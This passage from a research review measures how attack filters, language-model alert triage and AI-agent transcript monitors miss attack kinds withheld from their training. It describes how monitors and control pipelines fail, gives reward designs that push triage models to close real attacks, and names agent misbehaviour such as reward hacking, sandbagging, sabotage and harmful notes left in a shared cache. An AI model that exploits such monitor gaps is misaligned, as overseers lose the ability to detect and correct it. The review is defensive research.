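- XML external entities, which misuse a feature of the XML data format
- Log4Shell and Shellshock, which exploit two well-known software flaws.

The collection's own test software sends every attack in the same bare request. A classifier given only the address and field names could therefore separate attacks from harmless traffic perfectly. To remove this shortcut, Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted each attack into a real request in place of one field's value. The same classifier then did no better than chance.

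For each of the seven families in turn, they removed every example from the data used for training, recalibration and setting thresholds, then measured how much of that family each filter escalated. Three of the filters, ModernBERT, Laya and an n-gram model, were detectors trained on the other six families. ModernBERT is a small pretrained language model and Laya is a somewhat larger open model, both trained further on this task. The n-gram model is a logistic regression on short strings of characters.

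They compared these with filters that had no training on the operator's attacks. Two were hosted zero-shot models, Jev from TypeSafe AI and Clef from Cloudflare. Jev costs about $26 per million requests, so an operator could afford to run it on all traffic. The comparison also included the OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely used set of hand-written attack patterns, and an anomaly detector fitted only to harmless requests.

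### The same attacks, known and withheld

A path traversal attack contains a file name such as ../../../boot.ini, in which each ../ moves up one folder. When the training data included other traversal attacks, all three trained detectors caught nearly all of them. Kisielewicz and colleagues then gave the same requests to detectors trained without any traversal attacks.

| Detector | Traversal attacks escalated when the family was known | Same attacks when the family was withheld |
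|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, after training | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| n-gram model | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The n-gram model did worse than chance, since a random 5% of all requests would have included about 5% of the attacks. The true gaps may be somewhat smaller, because when the family was known, variants of one attack could end up in both the training and the test data, raising the scores in the first column. But even a large correction for this would leave most of the loss.

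The filters did worst on traversal. The next table shows the share of each withheld family that they escalated at the 5% budget. The ModernBERT figures are averages over three training runs.

| Withheld family (number of test attacks) | ModernBERT | Trained Laya | n-gram model | Jev | Clef | Rule set | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (2,839) | 98% | 94% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
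| Path traversal (2,858) | 56% | 32% | 3% | 99% | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| Command execution (1,162) | 98% | 97% | 86% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 56% |
| SQL injection (427) | 94% | 93% | 68% | 99% | 99% | 81% | 55% |
| Log4Shell (104) | 82% | 98% | 36% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 60% |
| XML external entities (35) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Shellshock (23) | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 70% |

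ModernBERT came within two percentage points of Jev on four of the seven families, so withholding a family from a filter does not always hide it. The most likely reason is that most of these attacks share signs. For example, an encoded opening parenthesis appears in at least 67% of attacks in each of four families and in 0.2% of harmless requests, but never in traversal attacks.

Much of the n-gram model's apparent skill came from such accidents of encoding. When Kisielewicz and colleagues decoded the requests and refitted the model, the share of withheld cross-site scripting attacks it caught fell from 88% to 15%, and the share of withheld command execution attacks fell from 86% to 14%. ModernBERT's results barely changed. A filter can therefore seem good at detecting new kinds of attack because the kinds in a benchmark share a trait that real new attacks might lack.

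The traversal attacks had an obvious sign. None of the harmless training requests contained ../ in a field's value, so a filter could have used it as nearly perfect evidence of an attack. With traversal withheld, little in training pushed the detectors to learn this, much as logistic regression leaves a feature's weight at zero when the feature never appears. ModernBERT was most confident that the attacks were harmless when the ../ was unencoded. It gave 76% of these plain attacks a probability of being an attack below 0.05, but only 34% of those that hid the slash in an irregular encoding, perhaps because odd encodings look more like the attacks in its training data.

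### Confident misses and the luck of a training run

A filter confidently missed an attack if it gave the attack a balanced-scale probability below 0.05. Averaged over its three main runs, ModernBERT confidently missed 56% of withheld traversal attacks and 38% of withheld Log4Shell attacks, but only 3% of withheld cross-site scripting attacks. Trained Laya confidently missed 76% of withheld traversal attacks. Jev and Clef confidently missed about 1% on average over the three largest families.

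ModernBERT's results also depended on chance. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained it ten times without traversal attacks, and the runs differed only in their random seeds and in small numerical variations on the graphics processor. The share of confident misses ranged from 37% to 60%, and at the 5% budget the runs escalated between 50% and 81% of traversal attacks. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of the known attacks, so an operator who tested only on those could not have told the best run from the worst.

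A filter that averaged the probabilities from all ten runs escalated 75% of the withheld traversal attacks. It still confidently missed 38%, so the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

### Filters with no attack training to lose

Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of every family at the 5% budget. The rule set escalated 81% to 100% of each family, and the anomaly detector escalated 46% to 94%. Withholding a family could not affect any of these results.

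A filter without the gap can still perform poorly. The anomaly detector caught less of every family than ModernBERT did, even traversal, ModernBERT's worst. The zero-shot approach also failed with weaker models. Three small open models, including Laya before its training, escalated at most 23% of any family, so a broad question helps only if the model can answer it.

The rule set was not trained on the attacks, but its developers knew about them. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore also tested a release from June 2021, six months before the public learned of Log4Shell, when the attack was still new to the developers. With its standard settings, this release blocked every Log4Shell attack placed in an ordinary field, because an older rule against shell commands happened to match their punctuation. But attackers also put Log4Shell in request headers, which that rule does not read, and the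 release blocked 2% of those attacks.

Two attempts to add a signal of uncertainty did little to help. The first escalated requests when a zero-shot model gave inconsistent answers to four wordings of the question. For every zero-shot model tested, this caught fewer withheld attacks than the plain score did at the same budget. The second added a novelty score to ModernBERT, based on a request's distance from the groups in the training data. In one run, this raised the catch rate for withheld traversal attacks from 81% to 87% and changed the rate for every other family by at most four percentage points.

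Operators may want to save money by using a cheap filter to select the traffic that a better one checks. When the n-gram model passed the 20% of traffic it ranked highest to Jev, the two together escalated 19% of the withheld traversal attacks, compared with 99% for Jev alone. The figure was 79% with ModernBERT in front and 97% with the rule set. AI companies that place several filters in a row face the same risk, because a later model never receives a transcript that an earlier one closed.

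### When reviewers can read far less

A 5% budget is large compared with the 0.02% budget of the hypothetical company whose staff read 200 of its million daily runs. Kisielewicz and colleagues also set a budget of 0.1%, one harmless request in a thousand, with thresholds based on 73,491 harmless requests.

| Withheld family | ModernBERT | n-gram model | Jev | Clef | Rule set | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
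| Cross-site scripting | 68% | 50% | 86% | 78% | 96% | 39% |
| Path traversal | 6% | 0% | 82% | 68% | 49% | 32% |
| Command execution | 94% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 46% | 33% |
| Log4Shell | 31% | 4% | 92% | 82% | 100% | 30% |

The ModernBERT column comes from the run that did best on traversal at the 5% budget, where it escalated 81% of those attacks. At 0.1%, it escalated 6%. Most traversal attacks therefore scored higher than most harmless traffic but lower than the most suspicious-looking harmless traffic, and a small team only has time to read the highest-scoring items. The same run escalated 94% of withheld command execution attacks, more than Jev did, so tightening the budget sharply reduced escalation of traversal but barely affected command execution.

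Jev and Clef also did worse. At 0.1%, Jev missed between 3% and 18% of each family and Clef between 9% and 32%. No filter caught every attack at the smaller budget, and the rule set, which isn't trained, missed about half of the traversal and command execution attacks.

### What the hosted models may already have seen

All seven attack families are public, so Jev and Clef may have trained on them, and their results may overstate how well they would handle an attack that nobody has described.

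To reduce this problem, Kisielewicz and colleagues collected exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, using a security scanner's templates. At the 5% budget, Jev escalated 98% of them, Clef 97% and ModernBERT 68%. Only nine exploits in a later batch concerned vulnerabilities published after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 66%. They were also new examples of known classes of attack, such as a familiar trick applied to a different product.

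Even these high rates don't come entirely from recognizing attacks. A scanner's requests also look unlike ordinary browsing because they contain administrative addresses and random strings. The researchers made harmless versions of 62 exploit requests by replacing the attack with a legitimate value, such as a search term or user name, and changing nothing else. If the models had reacted only to the attacks, they would have escalated about 5% of the harmless versions.

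| Filter | Exploit requests escalated | Harmless twins escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 37% |
| Clef | 98% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 2% |
| Rule set | 74% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 67% | 1% |

Jev scored every exploit above its own twin, so its scores did respond to the attacks. But its threshold came from browsing traffic, and many scanner-shaped requests exceeded it whether or not they contained an attack. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that anyone can download, was the best filter by the difference between the two columns. It came out in September 2024, before all of the dated exploits, so it could not have memorised them. Its result is better evidence than Jev's 98% that a zero-shot model can recognise an attack it has not seen, at least when the attack belongs to a known class.

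After the researchers added exploits from 2015 to 2024 to its training data, ModernBERT escalated 99% of the recent exploits, but also 89% of the harmless twins. Without the twins, this result would have suggested that training on old attacks had taught the filter to catch new ones. A classifier that never saw the contents of any field caught 93% of the exploits after the same training, so much of the improvement came from learning what a scanner's requests look like.

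Of the exploits, the filters most often missed authentication bypasses, which get past a login. Jev escalated 86% of these, Qwen2.5-7B 31%, ModernBERT 15% and the rule set 11%. Such a request may be an ordinary password reset sent by the wrong person, which no filter can detect from the text alone. The notes that an agent leaves in a shared cache are hard to catch for a similar reason, since their harm depends on what later agents do with them. Jev also missed one attack that was visible in the text, in which someone without a login told an AI agent's server to run a command through its terminal tool. Jev gave this request a probability of 0.17.

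Zero-shot models can also misjudge what is normal. On a set of artificial traffic from 2007, Jev gave 92% of the harmless requests a probability above 0.5 of being attacks, because they contained a lot of strange text. These false alarms used up so much of the 5% escalation limit that Jev escalated only 10% of one withheld family, LDAP injection, which targets directory services. ModernBERT escalated all of it. Kisielewicz and colleagues put little weight on this reversal because most attacks in four of the six withheld families contained the same run of encoded spaces, which gave trained detectors an easy cue. Still, the result shows that a model without local training can miss a warning because it flags too much harmless activity that it would have learned to ignore from an operator's own data.

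### Whether the pattern holds for network traffic

Researchers have run held-out tests on network intrusion detectors for several years. These detectors work from flow records rather than the content of messages. A flow record summarises a connection by its duration, packet counts and similar figures.

An early systematic test gave fairly reassuring results. In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with each of nine attack classes withheld in turn. On one version of their data, the neural network detected more than 80% of the attacks in each of eight withheld classes. The exception was "Fuzzers", attacks that bombard a program with malformed input. The neural network caught 20% of these and the random forest 15%, both roughly 70 percentage points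 lower than when the models had trained on that class.

Sarhan and colleagues did not hold the false alarm rate fixed. The neural network flagged 0.15% of harmless traffic in the Fuzzers test and at least twice that share in most of the other tests, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the drop. The choice of features also affected detection. When they described the same traffic with a different set of features, the neural network caught 76% of the withheld Fuzzers attacks and the random forest caught 51%.

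They found that the classes with low detection tended to differ most statistically from the rest, which fits the theory that a filter is least likely to miss new kinds when they share signs with old ones. But the relation was loose. The class "Generic" differed most on the first version of the data, yet the neural network caught 96% of it and the random forest 59%.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) fixed the false alarm rate at 1% and found much larger losses. He trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard set of network traffic, and withheld six attack families, one at a time. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. On withheld families, a random forest caught an average of 76%, XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) caught 40%, and two neural networks caught 26% and 23%. On a second dataset,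 the three detectors he tested averaged 83%, 71% and 28%.

When two attacks were similar, how well detectors caught the withheld one depended on which one it was. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack floods a server with traffic, and a distributed one (DDoS) does so from many machines. Detectors trained on DoS but not DDoS caught all of the DDoS attacks. When detectors were trained on DDoS but not DoS, the tree-based ones caught about 98% of the DoS attacks and the neural networks only 4%. An operator therefore cannot tell from the names of two attacks whether a detector trained on one will catch the other.

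Zaro's results also varied by chance between training runs, as ModernBERT's did. The random forest caught more than 80% of withheld port scans (probes for open entry points) in two runs and less than 26% in the other three. One neural network caught 88% of a withheld attack family in one run and none of it in four others, though that family had only 221 test records.

The choice of measure can hide such failures. In Zaro's tests, XGBoost ranked a withheld port scan above a random harmless record 95% of the time, but caught only 10% of the scans at a 1% false alarm rate. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that two detectors caught none of 159 records from two withheld families, while an overall accuracy score stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test records were harmless.

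Anomaly detectors gave mixed results. Two that Zaro fitted only to harmless traffic caught 10% and 5% of attacks on average, worse than any of his trained detectors. Harmless traffic includes many odd connections, and at a 1% false alarm rate an attack has to look odder than nearly all of them to be caught. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) found a different ranking using 2,000 records from NSL-KDD, an old dataset whose test half contains types of attack missing from its training half.

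| Detector | Known types caught | New types caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, trained on all labels | 76% | 26% |
| Anomaly detector (isolation forest) | 64% | 57% |
| Jev, zero-shot | 67% | 62% |

All three raised false alarms on a little over 2% of harmless records, so the comparison is close to one at a fixed false-alarm rate. The new attacks may be harder to detect than the known ones, but that seems to explain little of the random forest's 50-point drop, because the other two detectors lost only five to seven points. As in the web tests, nobody outside TypeSafe AI knows whether Jev was trained on this public dataset.

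### A contrary result from water networks

Alarms in a water supply can come from a cyberattack, a burst pipe, unusual demand or a broken sensor. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated such events and tested how well several filters identified the cause. They scored each filter from 0 to 1 across all four causes, and guessing would score about 0.25. A classifier trained on 200 labelled events averaged 0.91. When they withheld the type of event being tested from its training data, its score fell to between 0.23 and 0.26, while another filter, Jev, stayed at about 0.63.

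Part of that collapse was inevitable. Burst pipes were the only physical faults in the training data, so withholding them left the classifier unable to identify physical faults as a cause. But the classifier also recognised none of the withheld surges in demand, even though other harmless events remained in its training data. It kept its accuracy on sensor faults, which resemble one another.

The zero-shot advantage disappeared in a harder test. Mu and colleagues created new sets of events in which every type was new to the trained classifier but the four causes stayed the same. The classifier averaged 0.69 on these events, and Jev averaged 0.51. A filter trained broadly on each cause can therefore handle new events better than a zero-shot model.

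Mu and colleagues also used Jev as a triage filter in front of a slower language model. The filter closed an event only if Jev and a set of hand-written rules agreed that it was harmless. On events of familiar types, 84% of the closures were correct. On one of the new sets, the filter closed 76 of 200 events, and only 58% of those closures were correct. The 76 included 21 of the 50 cyberattacks, in some of which the attacker had disguised a change of pumps. The slower model would have missed most of these 21 too. It treated 20 of the 50 attacks as something other than harmless when it worked alone, and 15 when it worked behind the filter. Overall accuracy did not fall, so the usual measure of success did not reflect the loss of these five detections.

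## Experiments with language models that close security alerts

The filters in the web and network tests scored one request or connection at a time. A language model can work later in the pipeline, where it reads an alert and the events behind it and may close the alert before an analyst sees it. AI companies do something similar when they discard a monitor's false alarms before researchers read the rest. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale followed each attack through a whole detection pipeline and measured what such a model removes.

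### A simulated company with 26 types of attack

Canale modelled his simulated company on Google's published descriptions of its systems. It has 200 staff and 23 services, and its logs record about 415,000 events a day. He inserted 26 types of attack, such as a service that reads far more data than usual, or an engineer who uses emergency access when there is no emergency. He wrote ten of the types after tuning the detection rules, so they can stand in for new kinds of attack. He also inserted harmless activity that resembles an attack, including nightly backups and the use of emergency access in real emergencies.

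The pipeline has three stages. Detectors turn events into signals, each with a score *s*. A fusion stage then combines the signals about one person, device or service into a risk *r* between 0 and 1. Each signal gets the weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10),

where *f* is the number of times a day that its rule fires. The signal raises the risk from *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore produce a risk of 0.75, which is enough to raise an alert. In the third stage, a language model reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the person or service. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. The system closes the alert if the label is "benign" and the score is at least 0.7.

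### Attacks left with no alert

One attack can raise several alerts, for example on an engineer's account, on her laptop and on the service she logs in to. An analyst can still find the attack if the model leaves one of these alerts open, so Canale counted closed alerts and lost attacks separately. A lost attack is one that the earlier stages detected but that has no open alert left after triage.

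In a two-day simulation, the fusion stage detected 39 of 73 attacks. Canale tried two of Google's models on the 59 alerts that included part of an attack.

| Model | False alarms per day | Alerts on attacks closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 59 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. A team that tracked only its workload would see an improvement and miss the dismissed attacks. Every event the models cited was in the alert, so they misjudged real evidence rather than inventing it.

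More attacks reached analysts when flash-lite had more information. When Canale let it look up further events, the share of all 73 attacks that reached analysts rose from 30% to 47%, but false alarms also rose, from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. When he removed the background on people and services, the share fell to 21%.

These figures show that a language model can hide many true warnings. Because they do not separate new attacks from familiar ones, they do not show whether it hides new kinds of warning more often.

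### New and familiar attacks in a small trained model

Canale compared the two by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on alerts from ten simulated periods, leaving out the ten newer attack types. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the correct verdict and list the events that belong to the attack. He trained one version with a single pass through the data and another with two. He then trained the one-pass version further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each alert and training favours those that earn a higher reward.

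Every version then triaged the same 170 alerts on familiar attacks, 83 alerts on new attacks and 159 false alarms.

| Training | Alerts on familiar attacks closed | Alerts on new attacks closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| Supervised, one pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

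Every version closed a larger share of the alerts on new attacks. The second supervised pass reduced wrongful closures in both groups while the share of false alarms closed stayed the same, so the model had become better at telling attacks from false alarms, not just more cautious. But Canale trained the two-pass version only once, and the spread among the six reinforcement runs shows how much results can vary by chance.

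The new attacks may also have been harder to recognise. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which had no training on either group, closed 54% of the 83 alerts on new attacks and 45% of the attack alerts in a test set where more than nine in ten concerned familiar types. That nine-point gap is much smaller than the one-pass model's 25-point gap, so difficulty probably explains some but not all of the one-pass model's gap.

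Canale also ran reinforcement learning on a model trained with all the attack types. This model closed 23% of the same 83 alerts, while the first run trained without the new types closed 86%. Like the web tests, this compares results on the same attacks with and without those attacks in training. But it exaggerates the gap, because 67 of the 83 alerts were themselves in the training data of the model trained with all the types.

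The 83 alerts are also a narrow sample. Only four of the ten newer types raised alerts that reached the model, and 56 of the alerts concern a single type, the use of emergency access with no incident. The one-pass model closed 25 of those 56 (45%) but only about 5 of the 27 alerts from the other three types (19%), which is not far above its 11% for familiar attacks. The prompt may have contributed to the higher rate for emergency access. It describes on-call engineers' use of emergency access during incidents as legitimate, and the same use without an incident looks very similar.

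### How the reward could favour closing

During reinforcement learning, the model earned the following rewards for its verdicts. Smaller terms for citing the right events don't affect the argument.

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. Closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore pays better when

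1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4.

Calling the alert malicious earns 1.5*p* − 0.5, where *p* is the probability that the alert is an attack. Closing it earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

The model scores 1.5 points less for closing an attack than for sending it for review, and 1 point more for closing a false alarm. Under this reward, a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary review. In the earlier example, where a miss cost 100 times as much as a review, the threshold was 1%.

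Canale hypothesizes that a model fitted to familiar attacks may give new ones a lower *p*, which would put more of them below 0.4. He could not check this because the trained models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, a value they learned from the training examples.

He tried raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. In one pair of runs, closures of alerts on new attacks fell from 57% to 43%. In the other, they rose from 68% to 70%. The training method may explain why the change did so little. It takes the difference between each answer's reward and the average for the eight answers to the same alert, then divides that difference by the spread of the eight rewards. If the eight answers include only closures and reviews, a larger penalty increases the difference and the spread by the same factor, so the result doesn't change.

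In the only run whose training data included all attack types, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, which complicates the explanation. Canale suggests that the reward may pull a model towards a particular rate of closing, whether it starts above or below that rate. The runs are weak evidence about the mechanism, because only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of eight answers in each run contributed to training. The model learns nothing from a group in which all the answers earn the same reward.

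### Most new attacks never reached the model

The earlier stages missed far more of the new attacks than the language model did. Canale's tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of the types they were tuned on and 22% of the ten newer types. A fusion stage that also passed risk between linked people, devices and services detected 97% and 30%, respectively.

His recommended pipeline, which ends with Gemini 4, found 113 of 128 familiar attacks (88%) and 14 of 81 new ones (17%) over three simulations. Gemini 4 missed none of the attacks that reached it. The other 67 new attacks never raised an alert, so even a perfect model at the end would have missed them.

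Some of this loss came from missing detectors. Three of the newer types consist of an unusual volume of data in a single log, and nothing in the pipeline tracked those volumes. When Canale added a record of the normal volume for each hour of the day, the pipeline found 29 of 39 such attacks, up from none, with no extra false alarms. He wrote this fix after seeing the gap, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the pipeline would handle the next new type. The two groups also contain different attacks, so part of the fall from 88% to 17% may be because the later ones were harder to detect.

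Canale also measured how much ordinary change weakens a detector of new activity. In this test, attackers ran malicious programs that the company's computers had never run before, and one rule flagged any program the first time it appeared. The fusion stage detected 70% of these attacks when staff installed no extra harmless programs, but only 5% when they installed 300 new ones a day. The drop follows from the formula for *w*, which reduces a signal to 1/31 of its score when its rule fires 300 times a day.

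Canale restored most of the lost detection by adding a classifier that reads the program files. With 300 new harmless programs a day, the combined system detected 93% of the attacks. Detection fell to 61% when developers had built the harmless programs with tools absent from the classifier's training data. In that case, the classifier on its own raised 57 false alarms a day instead of 1.6.

### A policy that limits what the model may close

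The recommended pipeline sends rare and severe signals straight to analysts, along with any alert whose risk is at least 0.9. The language model may close the remaining alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

In the three simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of the detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, which determined only whether the other 25 did.

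| Model at the end of the pipeline | False alarms per day | Attacks lost, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one supervised pass | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, two supervised passes | 10.2 | 0 |

The confidence rule had no effect on the Qwen models, because their confidence score was always 0.9. Only the rules that kept alerts from reaching these models offered any protection.

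The limits on risk and confidence recovered four attacks that Gemini 4 would otherwise have lost, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Over the four and a half days that Canale scored, this comes to about 11 extra false alarms, or roughly three for each attack recovered. In the earlier test with flash-lite, the same limits recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day.

The quality of the alerts mattered more than the limits did. In one simulation, 37% of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 worked behind the simple fusion stage, and 67% did with the version that links people, devices and services. Both setups produced 3.3 false alarms a day. The linked version raises alerts on everything an attack touches. Over the three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert left. Counting closed alerts would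 therefore have made the model look too dangerous, while counting removed false alarms in the first test made it look too safe. The duplicate alerts also add work, since analysts still received about 124 alerts a day.

Canale then froze the design and generated three new simulations. Gemini 4 again cut false alarms, from 20.0 a day to 5.8, but this time it lost four attacks despite the policy. It lost 2 of the 16 new types of attack that the detectors had found and 2 of the 112 familiar ones. As with the small model, the share lost was higher for new attacks, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

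The policy has no special safeguard for alerts about new kinds of attack. An alert bypasses the model if its risk is rated high, and that rating comes largely from rules tuned on familiar attacks. A new attack that triggers only one or two of those rules is more likely to produce an alert that the model is allowed to close.

These percentages can't be applied directly to a working security team. Canale, the study's only author, designed the attacks, the detectors and the architecture under test. His simulation records every layer of activity, which real companies rarely do. It also contains about 49 attacks a day for 200 staff, and 57% of the alerts in the training data concerned attacks. In a company where nearly every alert is false, most values of *p* would be far below 0.4, and the same reward would favour closing almost every alert. When he ran the detectors and fusion stages on real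 login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found the intruders only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day.

### Other trials of language-model triage

Losses of this size also appear in data that Canale did not create. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed the logs of a four-day attack on a test network and asked language models to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The models could search the surrounding logs before deciding. GPT-4.1 closed at least 40% of the attack alerts under each of the five standard ways of organising the investigation.

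The models often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One common method, in which each search result guides the next step, closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. This could be a particular problem for new kinds of attack, because a model with no information about what an attack looks like may search in the wrong place. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

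Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third model may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or if the search has been thorough. This system closed 3% of the attack alerts. It sent 18% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 9% to 14% for the standard methods.

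The model missed 4 of the 5 alerts from the attack's two rare phases, but only 3 of the 220 from the two common ones. Tsegai and colleagues draw no conclusion from five alerts, and a rare kind of alert is not necessarily a new one. Three of the seven missed alerts also differed from harmless log entries only in details such as the time, so no reader could have told them apart by their text.

The researchers ran the unchanged system on a second recorded scenario, which included attacks absent from the first, such as password cracking and data theft. The system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. This was close to a test on new types of attack, although the researchers had not withheld any type. The result suggests that a general model with strict rules for closing alerts can cope with attacks its operator did not prepare for. But both scenarios come from the same public collection, so the attacks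 were already known, and 20 alerts leave a wide margin of error.

Errors can also depend on how obvious a harm is, even when every type is well known. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed warnings about flaws in software code. It dismissed 314 of about 1,400 real flaws, or 22%. It missed only 1% of SQL injection flaws and 2% of command injection flaws, where the path from an attacker's input to the damage is visible in the code. It did much worse on flaws without such a path, sometimes because it assumed protections that did not exist. The test used a public benchmark of established categories, so it did not directly measure how the agent handles new ones. But an agent could dismiss a new kind of harm for the same reason if the harm left no obvious trace.

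Some triage systems make little provision for new kinds of warning. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divided triage among several cooperating agents and tested them on investigations from real companies. The false alarm rate was 14%, compared with 25% for a single agent. The system sends each alert to one or more of seven fixed procedures, such as those for unusual logins or newly created accounts. If none of them escalates the alert, the system classes it as needing no action. One category for such alerts is "undetermined", which means there was not enough evidence. An attack that fits none of the procedures could be put in that category. Wei and colleagues did not test that case, though they acknowledge that the system may be sensitive to changes in the data.

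Several trials report high accuracy without separating new types of alert from familiar ones. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 96% and 100% of the true alerts in one public dataset, and each recognised four of five in another. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, trained a model on real alerts labelled by people and reached an overall accuracy of 82.6%. CrowdStrike also trained a separate model to estimate how likely each verdict was to be right, which addresses the problem with Canale's models, which always gave their confidence as 0.9. When an untrained model made these estimates instead, the system no longer caught anything at the high confidence needed for automatic decisions. The trained model's estimates could still be wrong about new attacks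 if its training data contained none.

Other experiments are too small to show much about missed attacks of any kind. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect results for a prototype on six artificial alerts, all of familiar types, but its advantage over simple rules came from a single alert. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tried an assistant on eight real tickets of common types at a university security centre. The assistant cut handling time by about 40%, but it could not close tickets by itself because an analyst reviewed every verdict.

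Microsoft uses a language model to add alerts instead of closing them. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that re-examines security incidents for activity that other tools missed. Over 120 days it raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customer feedback indicated that 80% of these alerts were correct. The existing filters had therefore missed real attack activity in a substantial share of incidents. The figures do not show how much of this activity was of a new kind, and they exclude attacks that never led to an incident.

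## Experiments with monitors that read AI agents' transcripts

In the security tests, filters fitted to known attacks sometimes missed most attacks of a kind that had been withheld from them, while strong language models that were asked a broad question usually did not. It is less clear whether this holds for monitors of AI agents, because few researchers have tested a monitor on a kind of misbehaviour withheld from it. The few tests that come close to this give mixed results, and the main recent benchmarks do not withhold any kind of misbehaviour.

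The primer from AISI defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. A monitor therefore has to detect an action and also judge that nobody intended it. The monitor's instructions or training examples provide most of the basis for that judgement when the misbehaviour is familiar, but the monitor has to work it out when the misbehaviour is new. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new, and their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. In AISI's tests of frontier models before release, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

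### How each type of monitor produces a score

A *prompted monitor* is a general language model that follows written instructions. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses a prompt that instructs the monitor to judge whether an assistant pursued a proxy, such as a test score, in ways that conflict with the intended task. The prompt then lists examples, including tampering with tests, sandbagging and flattering evaluators. The monitor reads the transcript, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability from 0 to 100. The examples cover known kinds of misbehaviour. The broad definition also covers kinds that the list omits, but the model may treat the list as complete.

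A *trained classifier* is a model that engineers have adjusted using labelled examples, so it learns known kinds of warning from the labels. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on 153,581 examples to detect misbehaviour in responses.

A *probe* reads the agent's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on these numbers, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Probes are trained on labelled examples, which is how known kinds of misconduct shape what they detect, but the labels can mark something broader than misconduct. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to score falsehoods as 1 and everything else as 0, then tested them on sabotage and concluded that they detect it effectively. Such probes could help detect new kinds of misbehaviour that involve deception,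 but they would help less with the agent that leaves notes in a shared cache, because the notes need not contain anything false.

Some methods use no list. *Hodoscope* (2026) splits agents' runs into single actions, summarises each action without its task-specific details, and places similar summaries near each other on a map. It then highlights regions where one group of runs, such as those on a particular benchmark, has many more actions than the others, and people inspect those regions. Like an anomaly detector, it can find behaviour that nobody has described, but only if the behaviour is more common in one group than in the rest.

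### An exploit that no prompt named

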